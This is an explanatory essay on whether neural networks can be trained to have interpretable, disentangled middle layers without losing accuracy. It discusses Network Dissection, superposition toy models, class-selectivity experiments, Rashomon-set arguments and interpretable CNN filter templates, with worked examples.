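# Can a neural network learn clear, disentangled middle layers without losing accuracy?

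## What the question asks and how a loss of accuracy is measured

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are mostly right. It does not require the middle layers, also called hidden layers, to hold anything a person would recognise, and much of what they hold is hard to interpret. Interpretability research studies what these layers compute. A smaller branch of this research tries to train networks whose middle layers people can read from the start, and the usual worry is that these networks will perform worse.

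*Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) surveyed the field when it dealt mostly with image networks. One section covers networks whose middle layers have what Zhang and Zhu called "clear semantic meanings". Each unit in such a layer represents one thing, such as an animal's head, in every picture. They wrote that training such networks is harder than understanding networks that are already trained, and that only a few studies had tried it, four of which they reviewed. Their own interpretable CNN adds a term to the training objective so that each unit represents one object part. Another study built a grammar of object parts into an object detector. In capsule networks, each unit outputs a short list of numbers instead of a single number. InfoGAN, an image generator, tied some of its input numbers to properties such as the rotation of a digit or the presence of glasses.

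The remark about difficulty was a judgement by two people who worked on the problem, and they cited no experiment for it. They also counted separating the features of an already trained network among the harder tasks, so they did not see the difficulty as limited to training. They wrote in their abstract that deep networks achieve their performance "at the cost of low interpretability", but they commented on the accuracy of only one of the four methods, the object detector, which they described as keeping its discriminative power.

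They wanted readable layers because a good test score can hide a bad method. In their example, a network judges whether a face is wearing lipstick. Masking the mouth, or pasting in a different one, did not change the network's score much, because the network relied on other parts of the face that tend to go with lipstick in the training pictures.

The problem was still open in 2021, when Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and colleagues listed ten grand challenges for interpretable machine learning. One was to disentangle a neural network completely using labels, and another was to do so at least partially without them.

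### The parts of a small image classifier

Suppose a network has to sort small greyscale photographs into cats, dogs and birds. Each photograph enters as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer might have sixteen filters, each a small grid of weights, perhaps three by three, that slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath, adds up the products and sets any negative sum to zero. The result is an activation, which is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Each of the sixteen filters therefore produces its own map of activations.

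The second layer's filters slide over those sixteen maps instead of the pixels, so they can detect combinations, such as an edge next to a curve. Filters a few layers later can detect an ear or a beak. The last layer turns its input into three probabilities. A layer's representation of a photograph is all the activations it produces for that photograph. Networks built from sliding filters are called convolutional neural networks, or CNNs.

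The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If a photograph shows a cat and the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; at 0.1, it is 2.30. Training adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. Accuracy is a coarser measure, the share of photographs for which the right answer got the highest probability. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the loss on that photograph more than doubles, from 0.22 to 0.51, but accuracy stays the same because "cat" is still the most probable answer. Language models use the same loss, applied to the next word or word fragment in a text, and researchers who compare them often report loss alone.

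*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number and could have a meaning of its own. A unit can be a neuron, one filter's channel in a CNN, or a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of many neurons.

### Separate, nameable, used

People who call a layer interpretable may mean that it has any of three properties. If photographs of cats, dogs and birds also vary in lighting, the layer keeps its factors apart when one unit changes with the lighting and other units change with the animal. It has nameable units if a person can look at the patches that activate a unit and name what they show, such as a beak. A unit contributes to the prediction if changing its activation changes the output. A layer can have one of these properties without the others.

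In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer in a version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise scenes. Each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones, and the number of distinct concepts that the units matched fell by 80%. The predictions need not change, however. If the original network computes g(f(x)), with f the part up to this layer and g the rest, then a network that receives the rotated layer Qf(x) can undo the rotation first and compute the same output. A rotation also preserves angles, so factors that lay along separate directions still do, but they no longer line up with single units. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is neither a prerequisite for discriminative power nor an inevitable result of it, and has to be measured separately.

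A unit may also respond consistently to something that has no name. Zhang and Zhu allow for a filter that fires on the same unnamed spot on every horse or bird.

Nameable units that the prediction does not need are harder to spot, because they can be mistaken for success. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard check. If a neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, then ablating it (switching it off) should make the network worse at recognising dogs. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Overall accuracy is insensitive to this kind of damage, however. If a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, losing the ability to recognise one class altogether lowers overall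 accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Ablation can also mislead because a neuron may have a near-duplicate in the same layer that compensates for its removal.

Similarly, a network may not use information that can be extracted from one of its layers. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a layer's activations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations.

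Ordinary networks often make predictions using units that nobody can name. Many of these units are polysemantic, meaning that several unrelated things activate them. Räuker and colleagues say that any single description of such a neuron is likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that attackers can exploit these neurons. Zhang and Zhu describe a milder case, a filter that responds to both the head and the tail of an animal.

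### Two routes to a readable layer

Räuker and colleagues divide the methods by when they are applied. In built-in interpretability, the designer intervenes during training by changing the loss (for instance, to penalise a filter that responds across the whole image), changing the architecture, or supplying labels for the middle layer as well as the output. Post-hoc explanation analyses a finished network without changing it. Network Dissection and the sparse autoencoder are both post-hoc methods. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a very large dictionary.

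In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that explaining black boxes after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, and that the better approach is to design models people can interpret from the start. Most work on the insides of networks has nonetheless tried to explain networks that are already trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such work, has a section on interpretability by design, but it takes up about three of more than 120 pages.

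The two routes use the same measuring tools. A score that Bau and colleagues devised for finished networks works just as well on networks trained to be readable, and comparing the two kinds of network depends on that.

### How researchers score clarity

Network Dissection measures how closely the areas of a picture that activate a unit match a concept that people have marked there. Bau and colleagues assembled a set of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each object, part, material, texture and colour appears. They ran the images through the network and recorded where each unit was active, keeping only the strongest 0.5% of its activations. They then scaled the resulting activation maps up to the size of the picture and laid them over the human markings. A unit's score for a concept is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, with both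 areas summed over the data set before dividing. A unit that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has at least one detector.

The 0.04 threshold is lenient, although Bau and colleagues report that changing it leaves the ranking of networks stable. The way the method handles unlabelled and multiple concepts needs more care. It doesn't count a unit as clear for responding to something missing from the labelled set. When a unit passes the threshold for several concepts, the method records only the best match, so it can count a polysemantic unit as a clear one.

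Zhang and Zhu describe a second score, location instability, which can be computed without naming what the filters detect. For each picture, it uses the distance between the point where a filter fires most strongly and a known landmark, such as the head, as a fraction of the picture's diagonal. If the filter tracks one part, such as a shoulder, that distance should vary little from picture to picture. The score is the standard deviation of the distance, averaged over landmarks and filters, and lower is better. Because it measures consistency, it is closer to a test of whether factors are kept separate than of whether they can be named.

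Human raters can check automatic scores. Bau and colleagues showed raters fifteen image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that raters agreed with. For those units, a second group of raters accepted the human descriptions 91% of the time, and raters accepted the automatic labels 71% of the time. In the first layer, raters accepted the human descriptions 82% of the time but the automatic labels only 37% of the time, because the labelled set had few words for the simple patterns found there.

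Human raters are slow, and a language model can have tens of thousands of concepts to check, so Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs used another language model as the rater. Each named concept in their network makes certain words more or less likely in the prediction. The rating model receives the concept's name and description, along with the words whose probability it raises most, and rates how well they match from 1 to 5. This rating covers only the concept's effect on the output, so Madsen and colleagues use labelled text to score separately whether the concept switches on in the right passages.

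They also measure how much the model uses its concepts, with a metric called concept contribution. The score for each candidate word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, concepts the model learned on its own, and a remainder. Concept contribution is the share of the total size of these terms that does not come from the remainder. This share includes the self-learned concepts, so a high figure does not by itself mean that the prediction depends mainly on the named ones.

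Circuit size measures how much of a network a behaviour needs, without using names for the parts. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) wrote twenty small tasks in Python code, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They removed units by freezing them at their average activation. They then counted the surviving connections and took the geometric mean over the tasks. The measure includes a test of use, because the surviving parts must be enough to do the task. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test and found that performance collapsed when they deleted only the circuit.

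A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues call size a proxy for how understandable a circuit is, and they spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits to work out what the parts did. They also concede that freezing units at their average values is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the full network.

### Four ways to state the cost

The simplest way to measure a loss of accuracy is to train two networks of the same design and size, one with the constraint and one without, and compare their shares of right answers. In Bau and colleagues' experiments, three retrainings of AlexNet from different random starts all reached nearly 50.0% accuracy. Adding batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, raised accuracy to 50.5% and significantly reduced the number of concept detectors. In another run, they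 tripled the width of the last convolutional layer and got many more detectors, with accuracy half a point lower. But they also removed the large, fully connected layers that normally follow, so the two networks were no longer the same size, and it is hard to say what caused the drop in accuracy.

Size is an especially poor basis for comparing language models, because the components that make them interpretable add parameters. The concept layer that Madsen and colleagues use makes up about 89% of the parameters in their 10-million-parameter setting and about 4% at 8 billion. They instead compare loss at equal compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. For a given compute budget, they train models of four to six sizes, each on as much text as the budget allows, then draw a curve through the losses and take its lowest point. They do this at four budgets, with and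 without the concept layer, which gives two lines of loss against compute to compare.

The loss of accuracy can also be measured as the extra compute a constrained network needs to reach the same loss as an ordinary one. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) defines a compute multiplier for training algorithms as the compute that method A needs to reach the loss of method B, divided by the compute that B used. If A is the constrained network and B is the ordinary one, this ratio measures how much more compute the constraint requires. Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run.

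None of these figures includes the work of labelling. People labelled the images behind Network Dissection at the pixel level, but those labels were used only for measurement. Madsen and colleagues need labels for training, so they built a system that sorts text into more than 33,000 concepts and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens, or word fragments. Their formula for training compute covers the language model and its concept layer but not the labelling. Zhang and Zhu, by contrast, hoped that readable layers would reduce the number of labels needed later, and they describe one method for locating object parts that matched or beat its rivals with between a sixth and a third of the part annotations.

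Losses and compute multipliers are easy to confuse, because a small difference in one is a large difference in the other. The link between them is a scaling law. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute. For their ordinary models, Madsen and colleagues find that the best loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.06:

L = a × C^(−0.06)

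If a constrained model's loss is 1% higher at every budget, it must cut its loss by a factor of 1.01 to get back to L. Because loss is inversely proportional to the 0.06th power of compute, this takes 1.01^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.18 times the compute, or about 18% more. A 5% gap takes about 2.25 times the compute, and a 10% gap nearly 5 times. A model that needs 100 times the compute has a loss about 32% higher at the same budget. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. Madsen and colleagues find an exponent of 0.053 for an ordinary language model that fills in masked words, and there a 5% gap takes 2.5 times the compute.

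Text is partly unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero however large the model, but the formula omits this limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the fuller form, L = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where L∞ is the floor, and treats any such law as a local description of the data. The figure of −0.06 comes from a fit without the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that such fits can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

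Omitting the floor does little harm for small gaps near the losses used to fit the formula, but it does more harm closer to the floor. Madsen and colleagues estimate a floor of about 1.86 for the same models. On a curve with that floor and the simple formula's steepness at a loss of 3.0, closing a 1% gap still takes about 18% more compute at that loss, but nearly 50% more at a loss of 2.2. These figures also assume that the constrained and unconstrained models improve at the same rate. If the constrained model improves more slowly, its compute multiplier grows with the budget, and a figure measured on small models will understate the extra compute that large ones need.

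## Reasons to expect a cost and reasons to expect none

The main theoretical reason to expect clear layers to reduce accuracy is that a layer has a limited number of units, and reserving each one for a single meaning may leave no room for some useful information. The main reason to expect no loss is that many prediction problems have a large number of almost equally good solutions, so it would be surprising if none of them were readable. Researchers have stated both arguments mathematically, which makes their assumptions explicit.

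### How a small layer can hold many features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, using networks small enough to analyse in detail. They start from an imagined large network in which every neuron stands for exactly one feature, such as a floppy ear or the name of a particular person. Its activations form a list x of n numbers. The toy network has to store this list in a smaller layer of m numbers and then restore it. A grid of weights W compresses the list into h = Wx. The same weights, transposed, expand it again, the network adds a constant (a bias, b) to each number, and a function called ReLU replaces any negative result with zero:

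x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature's column in W is its direction in the small layer. Features whose directions are at right angles do not affect each other, but a layer of m numbers has room for only m such directions. If the network uses more than m directions, some of them overlap, and one active feature then looks like faint activity in others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

The experiments used artificial features and varied two of their properties, sparsity and importance. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input; nonzero values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Importance, I, is the weight of a feature's error in the loss, which sums I × (x − x′)² over all features. In a network that distinguishes dog breeds, a floppy-ear feature would have high importance.

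When all five features were always active, the trained network used its two dimensions for the two most important features, one each, and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposed pairs, with each pair sharing a dimension, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never shared dimensions this way and kept only as many features as they had dimensions, however rare the features were.

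### Two features in one dimension

A small example shows why it matters how rarely features are on. Suppose there are two features, each independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), and the layer holds a single number. Weights of (1, −1) make the features share that number, h = x₁ − x₂. With zero bias, the network outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. Weights of (1, 0) instead reserve the number for the first feature, so the output for the second is always zero.

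| Features on | Probability | Shared: stored number | Shared: output | Shared: squared error | Dedicated: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

If each feature is on with probability p, sharing a direction has an expected squared error of 2p², because it fails only when both features are on and cancel each other. The dedicated direction fails whenever the second feature is on, so its expected squared error is p. When each feature is on 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with the dedicated direction, ten times as much. The two errors are equal at p = 0.5.

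Sharing depends on the ReLU. Without it, the first feature alone would produce the output (1, −1), with an error of 1 on the second feature. Sharing would then have an expected error of 2p, twice that of the dedicated direction at every p.

The boundary depends on the relative importance of the two features. If errors on the second feature are weighted I times as much as errors on the first, with I below 1, sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p² and dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip. Sharing therefore has the lower loss when p is below I/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, this threshold is about 9%.

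The bias also moves the crossing point. A network that drops a feature can output the feature's average value, p, instead of zero, which reduces the error from p to p(1 − p). This equals the sharing network's error, 2p², at p = 1/3. If the sharing network also uses its best bias, the crossing point is about 0.38. At p = 0.05 the bias hardly matters, because it only reduces the error with a dedicated direction from 0.05 to 0.0475.

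Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a version of this problem with graded features, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. As the features became rarer, the best arrangement switched abruptly, which they compare to a phase change in physics. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who reproduced some of their experiments, found an exact solution for networks without a bias term and showed that part of the boundary between arrangements is smooth. He also found another arrangement, for features that are both common and important, in which the network gives the two features similar weights and confuses them.

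A direction in these networks need not coincide with a neuron. Features began to line up with neurons when Elhage and colleagues also added a ReLU to the small layer. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature as long as the features were active at least half the time. When the features were active only 5% to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic.

Features could also share neurons when the network had to compute a function of them. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to produce the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, each neuron mixed several of them and the network still gave useful approximations.

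### From the toy to real networks

Many real features are probably far rarer than 5%. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the group, whose names presumably make up much less than one in a million tokens. Superposition might therefore make a network behave like a much larger one. They thought real networks could probably be trained without superposition, perhaps by penalising activations, but expected a large loss of performance. They also suggested that superposition may be a major reason generative models are hard to disentangle. Disentanglement research often assumes that a few important factors explain the data, but many rare features that matter little individually could matter a lot together.

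The prediction of a large loss applies to networks with a fixed number of neurons, but Elhage and colleagues note that the real constraint is the amount of arithmetic. Ordinary networks do arithmetic for every neuron, active or not. A network that did it only for active neurons could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without extra computation. Mixture-of-experts models achieve part of this saving by running only a few blocks of neurons on each input, although a rarely active neuron can still mix meanings.

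The toy model also differs from a real network in ways that affect how much disentangling hurts performance. It is trained to reproduce its features, so every feature it drops adds to its loss. A classifier, by contrast, may be able to ignore much of its input without losing accuracy. Elhage and colleagues also chose how common and how important the toy model's features were. Both affect how much performance suffers, and nobody knows either for a language model. Most of the experiments used independent features, whereas real features such as fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. When the researchers made features occur together, the networks tended to place them at right angles.

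Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

Later theory supports both sides. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues that superposition helps a network emulate circuits efficiently, which strengthens the case that disentangling reduces accuracy. It also cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally, from sparsity penalties or noise in the neurons, even when the network has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately. Separating the meanings in those neurons should therefore reduce accuracy very little.

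Overlap may also make a network's weights hard to read. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider interference in the weights a central issue for understanding a model's circuits in general, beyond its behaviour on a single example.

### Training units to be more or less selective

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) directly tested how class selectivity affects accuracy in image classifiers. Class selectivity is the degree to which a unit responds to one class of image more than to the others. Most earlier studies had removed selective units from trained networks, which cannot show whether a network needed to develop such units.

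For each unit, here a filter's whole activation map, Leavitt and Morcos averaged the activation over the pictures in each class and calculated an index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over the remaining classes. (A tiny added constant prevents division by zero.) The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. They then subtracted α times the network's mean index from the training loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. The term covered every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which must be selective to classify.

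They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They ran each setting twenty times from different random starts. Without the extra term, ResNet18 had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12, about a third of its usual level, before the gain disappeared, and accuracy dropped below 51.6% only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest value of α they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

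On CIFAR10, ResNet20 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. The VGG network lost half a percentage point when selectivity fell by a factor of five. Increasing selectivity reduced both networks' accuracy.

A network penalized for having selective units could move that selectivity into combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations they could find. These were also less selective in the networks trained against selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos also ruled out dead or mostly silent units as the cause of the accuracy loss when they increased selectivity.

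This is good evidence against requiring each unit to respond to a single class, at least in image classifiers, the only networks tested. It is weaker evidence against nameable units in general, because a unit can be clear without being class-selective. Suppose five of ten animal classes have fur. A unit that is equally active for those five classes and silent for the others is an ideal fur detector, but its class selectivity score is only 0.38. Training for a higher score would push the network to replace it with something closer to a detector for one furry animal. Losing features that several classes share is a plausible reason for the fall in accuracy, and those features would also have helped someone trying to understand the network.

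### Gains when labels are wrong or scarce

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, challenged the belief that monosemantic features must reduce accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent two altered copies of the same picture similarly and different pictures differently. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its final representation.

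They compared these ordinary features with two clearer kinds. The first came from non-negative contrastive learning, which allows no negative numbers in the representation during training. As a result, almost all the pictures that activate a given dimension come from the same class. The second came from a sparse autoencoder fitted to the ordinary network afterwards. To test the features under noise, they replaced some of the classifier's training labels with wrong ones.

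| Data set | Features | Accuracy, correct labels | 10% wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 66.8% | 63.1% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | Non-negative | 66.7% | 65.4% | 62.3% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 54.5% | 53.4% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-negative | 52.8% | 53.9% | 52.3% | 44.9% |
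| CIFAR-100 | Sparse autoencoder | 54.4% | 53.9% | 51.3% | 39.1% |

With correct labels, the networks with clearer features were slightly less accurate in all four comparisons, by at most 1.7 points. They were more accurate once a tenth of the labels were wrong, and much more accurate when nine-tenths were wrong. They were also more accurate when noise corrupted the images.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the labelled pictures. Keeping the representation non-negative raised accuracy on new pictures by 3.9 points but lowered it on the training pictures. This suggests the constraint helps by preventing the network from memorising its training set, which matters most when labels are few or unreliable.

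Their results for language models are harder to interpret. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat by training a small set of added weights, whose activations they forced to be non-negative. Compared with the usual method, accuracy on a sentiment test rose from 92.8% to 94.8%, and an instruction-following score rose from 14.1 to 14.5. But they measured clarity by counting how many of the added activations were zero, which does not show that a person could say what the others represent.

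Zhang and colleagues also studied the toy model of superposition. Shared features classified better than dedicated ones on clean data, as Elhage and colleagues' argument would suggest, but worse on noisy data. For the smallest case, Zhang and colleagues proved that the dedicated feature x₁ separates two classes at least as well as the shared feature x₁ − x₂ once a quarter or more of the labels are wrong. With clean labels, the shared feature is better. But their features are active 80% of the time, far above the point at which sharing stops helping in the on/off example, so the proof does not cover the rare features that are the main reason to expect disentangling to reduce accuracy.

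Leavitt and Morcos found that tying units to classes did serious damage, while Zhang and colleagues found almost none. One difference is which layers they constrained. Zhang and colleagues' non-negative learning constrains the final representation, from which a linear classifier has to read the class anyway. Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity term also acted on early layers, where units detect edges and textures that many classes share. The choice of layers cannot fully explain the gap, because Leavitt and Morcos saw similar results when they applied their term to only the last three layers. Their method also rewards selectivity without limit as α grows, whereas a non-negativity constraint leaves the degree of selectivity to be determined by training.

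### Many good models, some of them simple

The best-known argument for expecting no loss of accuracy also depends on noise. Rudin argues against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, partly because simple models are as accurate as complicated ones on many problems. She and colleagues at Duke have since tried to prove when this should happen.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) responds to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Breiman had also noticed that many different models often have about the same error on a data set, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that these two observations are generally incompatible, because a large collection of good models is likely to include some simple ones.

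Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f, within some chosen family, whose loss on the training data is within a margin θ of the best:

loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the whole family that falls in the Rashomon set. A large set can lead to simple models. For example, if the family is high-degree polynomials, a large Rashomon set may contain whole neighbourhoods of similar, accurate polynomials. If lower-degree polynomials approximate the high-degree ones so well that every neighbourhood of that size contains at least one, then the Rashomon set includes a lower-degree polynomial that is nearly as accurate as the best high-degree one. The argument fails if the neighbourhoods are too small or the lower-degree polynomials approximate the high-degree ones badly.

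Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise in the outcomes makes the set of nearly equally accurate models large. Suppose one model is wrong about 1% of cases and a simpler one about 3%, and a test set has 1,000 cases. With correct labels, the measured error rates have standard errors of about half a point or less, so the two-point gap is easy to see. Flipping a random 30% of the yes-or-no labels raises the measured error rates to 30.4% and 31.2%. The gap is then only 0.8 points, and each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference can no longer be detected reliably.

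*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes how noise leads people to simpler models. Noise makes the loss vary more between samples of data, so models do worse on new data than on their training data. An analyst who sees this chooses a simpler family of models, in which a larger fraction of the models come close to the best.

The evidence comes mainly from tables of data, with a row for each case and a column for each measured property. Semenova and colleagues examined 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth for classification and polynomials of increasing degree for regression. In all 52, the loss first fell as the family of models grew, then levelled off while the Rashomon ratio shrank. They also found that when the Rashomon set was large, most machine learning methods performed similarly and accurate interpretable models existed.

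Rudin cites a credit-scoring example that Bruce Hoadley of the firm Fair, Isaac gave in reply to Breiman in 2001. Models using 27 to 36 borrower characteristics did equally well on test data, and an interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin thinks simple models usually do as well as complex ones on noisy data, provided that "simple" includes carefully optimised decision trees and models that add up a separate curve for each variable. She agrees that plain linear models are often too simple.

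Even when a simple, accurate model exists, it may be hard to find. Semenova and colleagues note that finding the best small decision tree or rule list can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They suggest running several standard methods before starting the search. If these all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set (the set of models with near-best accuracy) is probably large, and the search is probably worthwhile.

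### Does the argument extend to images and text?

Rudin does not claim that the Rashomon argument extends to images. A picture that contains a chair always contains one, so the right label is not random. She calls such problems non-noisy and says the Rashomon effect may not exist for them to the same extent. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing and have clearly outperformed older methods there. By Semenova and colleagues' test, this suggests that the Rashomon set contains few models from the simpler families.

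Rudin puts language in the non-noisy group too, but she defines a noisy problem as one where the answer is random given the input, and the next word of a text often is. Larger language models nevertheless keep achieving lower losses, so noise alone does not make models indistinguishable. The amount of data also matters. In the example with flipped labels, testing on a million cases instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to about 0.05, making the 0.8-point gap obvious. Language models train on so much text that even features useful only once in a million words can measurably improve the loss. A hospital with a few thousand patient records could not detect advantages that small.

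A further difficulty is that the Rashomon set is a set of functions, and a function does not determine what a network's middle layers look like. In the Rashomon argument, a network with clear units and a rotated version that makes the same predictions count as the same model. We therefore can't infer from the size of the set whether a network with clear layers is among the accurate ones. Even if the set is small, a clear network could compute the same function as an unclear one. It might need more neurons to do so, as Elhage and colleagues expect, in which case clear layers would require a larger network or more computation but would not reduce accuracy.

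In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin repeats that black boxes are unnecessary for many high-stakes problems with noisy data, such as loan decisions and predictions of criminal risk. She accepts them where mistakes matter little, or where a person can check and correct the output, as when software outlines organs in a medical scan. But she says "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability means for them. Two groups have trained language models to meet working definitions of interpretability. Gao and colleagues defined it as having small circuits, and Madsen and colleagues as building predictions from named concepts.

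## Image networks whose filters each stand for one object part

Rudin largely leaves images out of the Rashomon argument, so only experiments can show whether an image network can have readable layers without losing accuracy. In an ordinary network, a filter in a late layer may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat. In an early experiment, *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) tried to correct this by training interpretable CNNs, whose late filters should each respond to one part of one kind of animal. They did this without labelling any parts. They expected a small loss of accuracy and tried to limit it.

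### Templates for where a part can be

A filter produces a map of activations with n rows and n columns. The filter's part can appear anywhere in the picture, so Zhang and colleagues drew up n² positive templates, one for each position, and a single negative template for pictures that do not contain the part. Each template is a grid the same size as the map. The values in a positive template fall with distance from its centre, counted in steps up, down, left or right:

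t = τ × max(1 − β × distance / n, −1)

Here τ is 0.5/n² and β is about 4. Every value in the negative template is −τ.

On a 3×3 map there are nine positive templates, and τ is about 0.056. This is the template for a part in the top left corner, in units of τ:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Middle | −1/3 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The method measures how well a map fits a template by multiplying the two grids cell by cell and adding up the products. Suppose the filter fires with a strength of 36 on a cat's head in the top left corner and nowhere else. Its fit with the template above is 36 × 0.056 = 2. The fit is −0.67 with a template centred one step away, and −2 with all the others, including the negative one. Now suppose the filter also fires equally strongly on a leg in the bottom right corner. The leg contributes −2 to the fit with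 the top left template, which drops to 0. The template for the bottom right corner also gives 0, and the remaining templates give less. A blank map has a fit of 0 with every template, so a filter that responds to both head and leg fits no template better than a filter that responds to nothing.

On a larger map, the template allows for a part that spans several cells. On a 12×12 map, it is positive at the centre and every cell up to two steps away, which together form a diamond of 13 cells.

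The method then turns the fit into a likelihood, the probability of the map x given the template T:

p(x | T) = exp(fit of x with T) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(fit) over the filter's maps for all the training pictures, which makes the likelihoods for each template add up to 1. Given the top-left template, the head-only map is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the head-and-leg map. Dividing by Z also makes a blank map more likely under the negative template than under a positive one. Active maps fit the negative template badly, so its Z is small and a blank map gets a large share of the probability. Under a positive template, that share is smaller because some active maps fit much better.

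### The filter loss and the mask

Zhang and colleagues want each map to identify one template. They therefore add a loss to each filter equal to minus the mutual information between maps and templates, a measure of how much the map reveals about the template:

Loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x | T) × log( p(x | T) / p(x) )

The outer sum runs over the templates and the inner one over the maps. With their settings, every template has the same prior probability p(T), which is 1/10 on a 3×3 map. The loss is then lowest, at −log 10 ≈ −2.30, when every map identifies exactly one of the ten templates. It is zero when the maps carry no information about the template.

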